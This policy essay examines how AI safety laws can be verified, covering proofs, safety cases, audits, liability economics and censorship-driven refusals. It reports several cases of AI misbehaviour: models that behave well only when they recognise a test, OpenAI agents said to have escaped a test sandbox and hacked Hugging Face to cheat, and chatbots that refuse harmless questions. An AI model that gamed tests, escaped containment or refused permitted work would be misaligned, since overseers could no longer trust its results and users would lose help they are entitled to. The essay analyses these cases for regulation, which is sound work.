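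Even a low rate of real misbehaviour can go undetected in this way. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts in ordinary use but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of test prompts. In a test of 3,000 prompts, it would mistake only about 30 for real use. It would have a 74% chance of answering all 30 acceptably, and the tester would then report a failure rate of at most 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. Adding prompts of the same kind would be inefficient, because the model would recognise 99% of them as tests. The tester would do better to make the prompts more realistic or to sample from real conversations.

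The numbers in this example are invented, and a model that recognises a test may still behave the same way. But a law that relies on a test score should not assume that the two rates are equal. The problem is worse for a public test, because a developer may train later models on text that describes it.

### What a proof can cover

A guarantee can be possible even when the inputs vary endlessly. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had produced mathematical proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). They show that each program will exit normally, without a crash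 or a memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes.

The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no one could test even a tiny share of them. A proof can instead use the program's instructions to show that a conclusion holds for every input, much as a proof about even numbers covers all of them without listing any.

People can accept a proof from Claude without having to trust Claude. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker examines each step and rejects an invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if a language model sometimes writes nonsense. The model can try again. Repeated attempts undermine a test with a pass mark, but they do no harm here because trying again doesn't make an invalid proof valid.

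The guarantee is narrow, however. It applies only to the chosen entry points and to a mathematical model of a particular kind of processor and of the Linux operating system. If the real machine differs from that model, the proof may not apply. Software that never crashes can also still produce wrong results. A library that opens photographs could turn every picture upside down without violating the guarantee. Ruling that out would require defining the right way up and proving a second property.

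Chip designers have long combined proof with testing. They prove that small parts, such as the circuit that divides numbers, are correct, and run randomised tests on the whole chip. An AI developer could similarly prove that the code around a model works as specified and test the model's answers.

A proof about a language model's answers faces two obstacles. The model's behaviour emerges from billions of numbers that no programmer wrote, so there is no readable sequence of steps to reason from. The second, harder obstacle is that the proof needs an exact definition of what it rules out. There is an exact definition of a program writing outside its memory, but not of a model giving false medical advice, since even competent doctors disagree about some of the answers.

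### Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers want to extend proof from software to AI systems that act in the world. The best-known proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, has three parts: a mathematical model of the world the system will affect, a precise specification of what must not happen, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model, or at least bounds the probability that it does.

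For an AI system that controls a chemical reactor, engineers have equations for temperature and pressure, and the specification might be that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar. The verifier could then prove that each action meets the specification before the system takes it, and a law could reasonably demand that proof. But the guarantee would be only as good as the equations. If they assume that valves never stick and one does, the reactor may still explode.

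AI can now write proofs that used to take experts years, so in one respect the proposal looks more practical than it did in 2024. But faster proof-writing doesn't produce a specification or an accurate model of the world. To prove that a chatbot will not harm its users, someone would need equations for how a worried parent reacts to advice. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, states that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that AI agents will always behave as intended.

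A developer can guarantee one property of an answer more easily than the safety of the whole model. In the painkiller example, a developer could require the model to put any dose in a separate field, and have an ordinary program compare it with the maximum for the child's weight before showing the answer. Engineers could prove that the program never lets a dose above that maximum through the field. They would also have to stop the model from putting a dose elsewhere in the text. Even then, the parent might enter the wrong weight, or the child might need a hospital instead of a painkiller. But the developer could keep an outcome guarantee limited to the number in that field, and the regulator could check it.

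When no one can write down a specification, another AI system might act as the judge. Yoshua Bengio and others have proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate risks without pursuing goals of its own, and could screen other systems' actions. Ball and colleagues object that such a judge would have to be about as intelligent as the system it supervised. If developers had a trustworthy system that capable, they could use it in place of the untrusted one.

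The objection is not conclusive, since a system that only predicts harm might be a good judge even if it would make a poor assistant. But unless someone can prove that the judge never errs, its approval is further evidence about an output rather than a guarantee, and a regulator would have to estimate its error rate with the same finite tests.

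## Can anyone verify that a developer took the required care?

A regulator can check how carefully a developer worked even if it cannot prove that the model will never fail. It can usually confirm that the developer ran a required test. It can also determine whether the developer followed its own safety framework, if the framework is clearly worded and the regulator has access to internal records. Showing that the test and the framework were good enough is much harder, because experts have few agreed standards for judging them.

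### One trial and three questions

Suppose the developer in the earlier example adds filters to its model and repeats its biological-weapons trial. This time, 30 of the 100 people using the model complete the harmless stand-in tasks, compared with 18 of the 100 using only a search engine. The gap is 12 percentage points. Adding the five-point safety margin brings it to 17, below the limit of 20 in the developer's framework. The developer releases the model, and an inspector comes to check its work.

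| What the inspector asks | Useful evidence | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial take place? | A dated report, the participants' answers, payments to them, logs of the model's replies | Little, unless the developer forges records |
| Did the developer follow its framework? | The framework in force on the day of release, fingerprints of the model files, minutes of the decision to release | The records are internal, and the framework may be ambiguous |
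| Was the trial good enough? | The tasks themselves, the participants' skills, the statistics, a repeat by independent experts | Experts may disagree, and no law or standard gives the answer |

A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the tested and released models have different fingerprints, the developer tested one model and released another. Outsiders usually don't have this evidence. In February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance".

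Gallagher asked Google about this for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and describes the exchange in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model. An inspector with the fingerprints of the older model and the one running Deep Think could have determined within minutes whether they were the same.

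Records alone cannot show whether the biological trial was good enough. The trial had only 100 people in each group, so the 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about zero to 24 points. The true gap could therefore exceed the limit of 20 points, and the five-point margin is too small to cover that uncertainty. To measure the gap to within five points either way, the developer would need about 550 people in each group. Even then, the inspector would have to judge whether the stand-in tasks resemble the hard parts of making a weapon, and whether the participants tried as hard as a real attacker would.

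Most process duties require only that the developer run tests and keep records of them. California's SB 53 also requires the developer to follow its own framework. The EU's Code of Practice requires state-of-the-art methods, so an inspector enforcing it also has to judge how good the developer's methods are, and a court applying a duty of reasonable care has to make a similar judgment.

### The EU's powers and its 36 evaluators

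The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and it acts through the AI Office. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model and to appoint outside experts. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. Article 93 allows it to require a developer to comply, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

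Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties, refusing access or giving misleading information. The Commission must first find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so it has to consider the developer's care even when the duty is only to produce a document.

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100. A staff of 36 can read many documents but could not often repeat a trial that needs 1,100 participants.

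The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from them that the office expects developers to have already worked out whether their models pose systemic risk, drafted their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's company represents developers before the AI Office, so it sees these requests firsthand but also has clients to advise.

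The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. The whistleblower channel may prove the most useful for finding out whether a developer followed its framework, because an employee may have seen colleagues skip half of a trial, which the finished report might not show.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Stan reports that they did so to cheat on the test they were taking. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security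 and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The answers to all of these questions come from the companies themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check what companies report, including computing power and test results. They also asked the Commission to go beyond information requests where necessary, first to evaluations and eventually to fines or removal from the market.

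### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in its own framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework requires safeguards against misalignment for models in that category, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Misalignment means behaviour that the developer did not intend, such as a model deceiving the developer's staff or sabotaging safety research.

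OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. Based on its tests and the judgment of its internal experts, OpenAI had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

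Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project said that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first at completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there has been no public ruling on the dispute.

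The two sides disagreed about what the clause meant and about what the model could do. Anyone can read and interpret the published framework, but OpenAI held most of the evidence on the model's autonomy. Under OpenAI's reading, the attorney general would have had to prove that the model had an ability that OpenAI could not measure reliably.

### Wording a promise so that a breach can be proved

A developer could have avoided this dispute with a more precise clause, such as "Before release, every model in the high category for cybersecurity must have safeguards A, B and C, whether or not it can work autonomously." If the developer wants autonomy to be a condition, it can name the test and the score, as in "if the model completes at least half of the eight-hour tasks on test T". It can also state that any change of wording applies only to models released at least 30 days after the change. A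 regulator could then compare the clause with the test log and the list of installed safeguards.

A numerical threshold helps only if the clause also specifies which models it covers. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, xAI published a framework that ruled out releasing a model if it lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Anyone could see that the score exceeded the threshold, so the dispute was about whether the threshold covered the model.

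The Midas Project's later allegation, made in September 2026, is easier to check because it concerns something missing from OpenAI's safety reports. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. In it, OpenAI promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no tiers in the safety reports for three releases between June and September, the last of them GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its safety work, and the newer document showed how this work matched legal requirements. But the Midas Project says the older framework does not cover loss of control.

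Anyone can search a safety report for a tier, so checking this allegation doesn't require an expert on autonomy. OpenAI could still argue that it assigned the tiers internally, since a promise to assign a tier is not necessarily a promise to publish it. A court would have to decide whether the risk summary that SB 53 requires is complete without the tiers. A promise in the framework to publish "the tier in each category on the day of release" would remove that doubt.

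Outside reviewers have also asked for more numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares companies' safety practices, credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework but advises it to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Quantitative thresholds would make breaches easier to prove, but they could still be set at the wrong level or rest on a poor measure of a model's danger.

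### When reviewers accept the conclusion but not the evidence

The most detailed outside reviews of a developer's safety work come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

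In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent it. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also came to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

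METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, covers the August report. METR again accepts that the risk was low, but considers it plausible that models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Here the disagreement is about both whether Anthropic applied its rule correctly and how good its evidence was.

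These reviews expose a problem for any duty of care, because a developer can be right about its model for poor reasons, just as a driver can run a red light and still get home safely. A regulator checking for care should therefore give more weight to METR's criticism of the evidence than to its agreement with the conclusion. The criticism also matters for later models, since a company that relies on its models' limited abilities to keep them safe will need better evidence when those abilities grow.

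Reviews of this depth are rare. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Gallagher cites, counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but found that outside assessments of whether companies follow them were still limited. Comparisons such as the Future of Life Institute's index cover more companies, but they are not audits of internal records, so a high score for a detailed framework doesn't show that the company followed it.

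### How a safety case works

A safety case is easier to audit than a collection of test results, because it shows what each result is meant to prove. The developer starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this model will not materially increase the risk of a biological attack", then divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. In the running example, the developer might argue that the model adds little to what a search engine offers, that filters block most of the remaining help, and that staff would notice and suspend a user who kept trying. An auditor can test each smaller claim, then check whether the main claim would follow if all of them were true.

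The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August (2026) has this structure, with eight numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is very unlikely. Four claims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, training processes that researchers designed to be adversarial, how Anthropic trained the models in question, and tests of their alignment. Another of the eight is that Anthropic has considered the possible threats well enough.

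How much confidence the claims justify depends on how they fit together. If a conclusion needs four independent claims to be true, and each is 90% likely, the conclusion is only about 66% likely. By contrast, if four independent safeguards each stop 90% of attacks, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all of them. But safeguards and tests often share weaknesses. A model that recognises tests could mislead its developer about both its abilities and its ordinary behaviour, which would weaken several claims at once. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument.

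Other industries have used safety cases for decades, with mixed results. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster. But in 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Contractors had recently completed a safety case for that type of aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had missed the hazard that the safety case should have identified.

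### What an auditor needs to see

METR's October and November reviews show how much verification depends on access. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the data behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

In November, METR had extensive internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. This disclosure is better than silent editing, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement,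 and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to Anthropic, evaluators need expertise, including knowing how tests can go wrong, and independence, so they can't own shares in the company they evaluate. For the biological trial, employee-like access could let evaluators see the participants' raw answers, the results of abandoned versions of the trial, and the messages in which staff settled on a five-point margin, and let them run further tests. The abandoned versions would show whether the developer had reported only the most reassuring trial.

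Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would exclude many of METR's staff from such work. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement as soon as an auditor finds something serious.

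A legislature can give auditors that authority, although New York dropped a compulsory audit from its bill before passing it. Auditors would also need a standard to audit against. Gallagher points out that an audit achieves little if the company wrote an undemanding framework, since the auditor will only confirm that the company followed it. In US financial reporting, an independent board writes the accounting standards and a federal agency oversees the board, so companies do not set the rules for their own audits. A similar body for AI could decide, for example, how many participants a biological trial needs, though it would still have to find experts who agree.

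### How courts judge care when an industry is young

Courts often begin with what other companies in the same business do. Few companies build the most advanced models, and their safety methods are only a few years old, so courts have little established practice to compare against.

Under US negligence law, a defendant can follow industry custom and still be found negligent. In 1928, two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather reports, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington went further. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, which is rare at that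 age, but the court held two of them negligent for failing to give a young woman a cheap and harmless test.

By contrast, when the Hangzhou Internet Court considered a chatbot's false answer about a university, it accepted safeguards that were normal in the industry. This difference could decide the case of the toddler and the painkiller. If no chatbot company checked children's doses, a developer could cite that in its defence in Hangzhou. A family in the United States could reply that simple dose-checking software is as available today as radios were in 1928.

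That reply works because the missing precaution is cheap and well understood. For catastrophic risks, a court may find no precaution comparable to the radio. Expert witnesses would probably disagree about whether a careful developer would have used 550 trial participants instead of 100, and whether a better trial would have changed the developer's decision. After a disaster, almost any omitted test also seems obvious in hindsight.

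A court can more reliably judge a developer's care by what the developer knew and promised. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, yet left out or removed safeguards when it tested its own models. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. If Bonta can prove these points, a judge can assess much of OpenAI's conduct without deciding what the best possible test environment would have been.

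An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). This resembles the tug owner's defence. But Bonta sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the court may not apply the same test as in a negligence case.

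The title page of the complaint does not cite SB 53. As Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the law did not cover the attack, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. One likely reason the attack was not covered is that SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

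Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, includes two counts of negligence and two of product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, the state may be able to argue that the chatbot's design was defective without proving how carefully OpenAI's staff worked.

Even a state with subpoena power can struggle to obtain the evidence. According to California Attorney General Bonta, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. It allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta's office had planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead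 on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*), but they would still need records to examine. The lawsuit now allows the state to seek documents and sworn testimony under court supervision.

A legislature could reduce this problem by making the developer prove that it took the required care, as the GDPR does for organisations that handle personal data. If the developer in the biological example had lost the participants' answers, the missing records would then count against the developer rather than the state.

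## What do outcome guarantees and test thresholds lead developers to do?

According to the standard economic model of liability, a developer that pays for exactly the harm its model causes will take the right amount of care. If it expects to pay much more, it becomes too cautious or withdraws the product, and if it expects to pay less, it takes too little care. Chinese models refuse many political questions that foreign models answer, which fits the prediction of excessive caution, but nobody has isolated the effect of the law. A test threshold gives developers a reason to prepare their models for the test rather than for real use.

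### How much care a developer buys

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out the basic version of the model. A company chooses how much to spend on care, and more care makes an accident less likely. The best level of care for society minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to launch a medical chatbot in another country, where a serious failure would cause $100 million of harm. The developer can choose among four levels of care. The last three columns add the cost of care to the payment the developer should expect, with the lowest total in bold. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

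| Spending on care | Chance of the harm | Total if the developer pays 100 | Total if it pays 500 | Total if it pays 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 50 | 4 |
| 1 | 6% | 7 | 31 | **3.4** |
| 3 | 2% | **5** | 13 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 1% | 8 | **12** | 7.4 |

The best level of care for society is $3 million, because spending another $4 million would prevent only $1 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays the full $100 million if the harm occurs, so its costs match society's and it spends $3 million. It also launches only in countries worth more than $5 million to it, which is the right decision for society too.

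If a large fine from a regulator raises the developer's cost per breach to $500 million, the developer spends $7 million on care and stays out of any country worth less than $12 million to it. A country worth $9 million to the developer then loses a chatbot whose benefits would have exceeded its costs. An outcome guarantee can easily have this effect, because a regulator may fine a developer for a wrong answer that hurt nobody.

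Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if it took the care the court requires. If the court requires $3 million of care, the developer spends exactly that, because spending less would leave it liable. But it ignores the remaining 2% chance of harm when it decides how widely to release the chatbot. It would launch in a country where the launch is worth $4 million to it, even though the launch costs society $5 million. Shavell (1980) first made this point in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, and it matters most for products that stay dangerous even when their makers are careful.

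### The advantages of a guarantee

An outcome guarantee lets the company choose how to meet it. A carmaker facing an emissions limit can change the fuel mixture, make the car lighter or install pollution controls, as the law professor Cary Coglianese explains in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015). The developer of the medical chatbot could retrain the model, add a program that checks doses, or stop the chatbot from answering questions about doses.

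Under a guarantee, developers also benefit from adopting better safeguards as soon as they exist. Suppose a new filter raises the cost of care to $4 million but cuts the chance of harm to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the filter lowers the developer's total expected cost from $5 million to $4.5 million, so the developer buys it. Under negligence, the developer has no reason to spend more than $3 million until a court raises the standard.

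Courts also need to know less under strict liability, since they don't have to judge how careful the developer was. Shavell adds that a negligence standard cannot include precautions that courts cannot observe. The attention engineers give to a worrying test result is probably one such precaution. Under strict liability, the developer benefits from that attention even if no outsider sees it.

Coglianese and Crum point out that a legislature still has to know in advance which outcome to forbid. This is easier for a tenfold overdose than for "false" medical advice in general.

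### When developers don't expect to pay

Some companies could not pay for the harm they might cause. If the developer has only $40 million in assets, it cannot lose more than that, so under strict liability it spends only $1 million on care. Negligence works better here because spending $3 million frees the developer from liability and costs less than the $3.4 million total in the table. With only $20 million in assets, however, it would spend nothing under either rule. (These figures ignore the fact that safety spending reduces assets.) Unlike Google, a start-up could not pay for the harm if its model contributed to one of the $500 million disasters in California's bills.

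Splitting the damages between companies has a similar effect. If the developer pays $40 million and the pharmacy chain that adapted its model pays the rest, the developer again spends only $1 million. Shavell shows that a negligence rule avoids this problem if courts set the standards correctly, because each company then has to pay for all the damage if it alone was careless.

Victims may also fail to trace the harm to the developer. If they trace it in only one case in five, the developer expects to pay $20 million for each $100 million of harm, and under strict liability it spends nothing on care. Shavell's solution is to divide the harm by the chance of having to pay, which gives a penalty of $500 million here. That amount was excessive when every breach led to a payment, but it is exactly right when only one in five does. Regulators rarely know the proportion. For chatbots it is probably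 low, since conversations are private and people may never learn that an answer was wrong.

Fines that regulators seldom impose have the same weakness. Nine of the ten undressing sites that researchers checked were still accessible in the EU when the EU's ban on them took effect. Their operators may have expected never to pay a fine, although the ban had only just begun.

Shavell discusses several remedies, including compulsory insurance and direct safety rules. Insurance improves a developer's incentives only if the insurer can observe its precautions and charge careless developers more. The insurer then has to judge the developer's care, so the guarantee loses one of its main advantages, which is that nobody has to make that judgment.

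### What Chinese models refuse to discuss

China offers the closest real test of an outcome guarantee for AI. The Interim Measures ban listed political content without exception, and companies usually have to complete a filing with the authorities before launching a public chatbot. A forbidden answer can therefore threaten a company's whole business, while an unnecessary refusal does it little harm. If the economic model is right, developers will make their chatbots refuse too much.

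In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each in separate conversations. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

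Some Chinese models also gave false answers more often. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models, though BaiChuan's rate was about 8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The ban on political content may undermine the softer duty of accuracy in the same article of the Measures. But models also invent facts when their training data contains little about a subject, so censorship may not explain every error.

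Pan and Xu considered other explanations for the refusals. Chinese text on the internet has been censored for years, so a model could learn to avoid a subject without any instruction from its developer. In that case, asking in English should remove much of the gap between Chinese and American models, but switching languages made far less difference than switching models. Technical weakness or different customers could also contribute, but these should affect harmless questions too, and the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions.

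ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predated the Interim Measures, refused least often of the four. The difference could reflect the new rules or ChatGLM's academic origins. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals. Most of the models date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to models in late 2026.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They tested ten models, varying one detail of a request at a time. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a request about political activity in China than to refuse the same request set in a foreign or fictional place. They were also more reluctant to help organise collective action than to express an opinion, even when the action was peaceful and supported the government. General caution cannot easily explain why the country named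 matters so much. However, Liu and colleagues warn that the overall gap between Chinese and American models depends on which models researchers include.

Deliberate compliance by developers seems a likelier explanation than training data for most of these refusals, since a model that answers a question about a protest in one country but refuses it for another has usually parsed the request correctly. Training data probably still plays a part. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports evidence of such bias in every model tested, and Fortune (2026) describes research suggesting that China's controlled media may also influence models built elsewhere.

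### Compliance or excessive caution?

A refusal to discuss Liu Xiaobo may be what the Chinese authorities want, so a high refusal rate doesn't by itself show that developers are too cautious. Refusals to answer harmless questions are better evidence of excess caution. DeepSeek refused when Pan and Xu asked it for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

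Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models also refused some mild political criticism that would not help anyone organise a protest, even though they could distinguish criticism from organising. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors left much criticism online and concentrated on collective action. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers block more than those censors did because they risk punishment for allowing too much but not for blocking too much. But the law bans harm to "the nation's image", which is vague enough to cover much criticism, so a developer that refuses it may be following sensible legal advice.

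Developers outside China can be very cautious without any such ban. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested questions about political figures and found that Google's Gemini had a clearly higher refusal rate than most models because of its safety filters. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of prompts about well-documented claims critical of China, but only 70% of prompts about benign claims. The paper attributes the difference to broad political caution. Fear of bad publicity may affect developers in a similar way to fear of a fine.

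Chinese models also seem to be cautious mainly about Chinese politics. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that from July to September 2025, DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 1.2% for GPT-5 and 3.9% for GPT-4.1. An earlier comparison, ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, found that the best Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship. If the ban makes developers too cautious, it does so mostly on subjects close to the forbidden ones.

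### Withdrawn products and missing features

There is less evidence that output rules drive products out of a market. Google left China after the government forced it to censor search results, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025), but that was years before modern chatbots. Apple, which uses OpenAI's technology elsewhere, made a deal for Alibaba to supply AI for its devices in China. 9to5Mac attributes this to China's insistence on approved Chinese-owned models, so the deal is weak evidence of the effect of banning particular outputs.

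Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, but that was the regulator's decision, so it doesn't show how a developer responds to a guarantee. Governor Newsom vetoed California's AB 1064, so we don't know whether it would have led companies to exclude teenagers from their chatbots.

Developers can also remove one feature and keep the rest of the product. Fortune (2025) reported that Tencent and Moonshot switched off photo recognition in their chatbots, Yuanbao and Kimi, during China's college entrance exams in June 2025, so students could not photograph a question and ask for the answer. The apps therefore did not have to distinguish exam papers from other photos, but everyone else also lost the feature during those hours. The message shown to users gave exam fairness as the reason and did not mention the Interim Measures. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao kept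 photo recognition available.

### Training to the test

If a law sets a test threshold of 90% and attaches no further liability, a developer gains nothing from reaching 95%, or from improving anything the test doesn't measure. Coglianese's *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) warns that rules based on results can work badly, and even create new problems, when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor the result. His summary in The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), distinguishes fraud from "teaching to the test", in which a company satisfies the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose.

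Volkswagen committed fraud with diesel cars that met emissions limits only in the laboratory, where their software apparently detected the monitoring equipment. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as people had assumed from the legal limits. The company evaded the US limit on nitrogen oxides for seven years, and regulators discovered this only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road. The fraud led to a $14.7 billion judgment against the company, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*.

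US truck-engine makers had a similar dispute with regulators in the 1990s. Their engines passed a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. But after some time on the road, onboard computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix to make the engines more responsive, which increased emissions. The manufacturers denied installing illegal "defeat devices" and settled for $83 million.

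An AI developer could do what Volkswagen did by programming its service to recognise official test questions and send them to a more cautious model. It could also stay within the rules and train its model on questions like those in the test, as China's standard recommends. Since some models can already recognise tests, a developer might even unintentionally produce a model that performs better in tests than in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's cars did.

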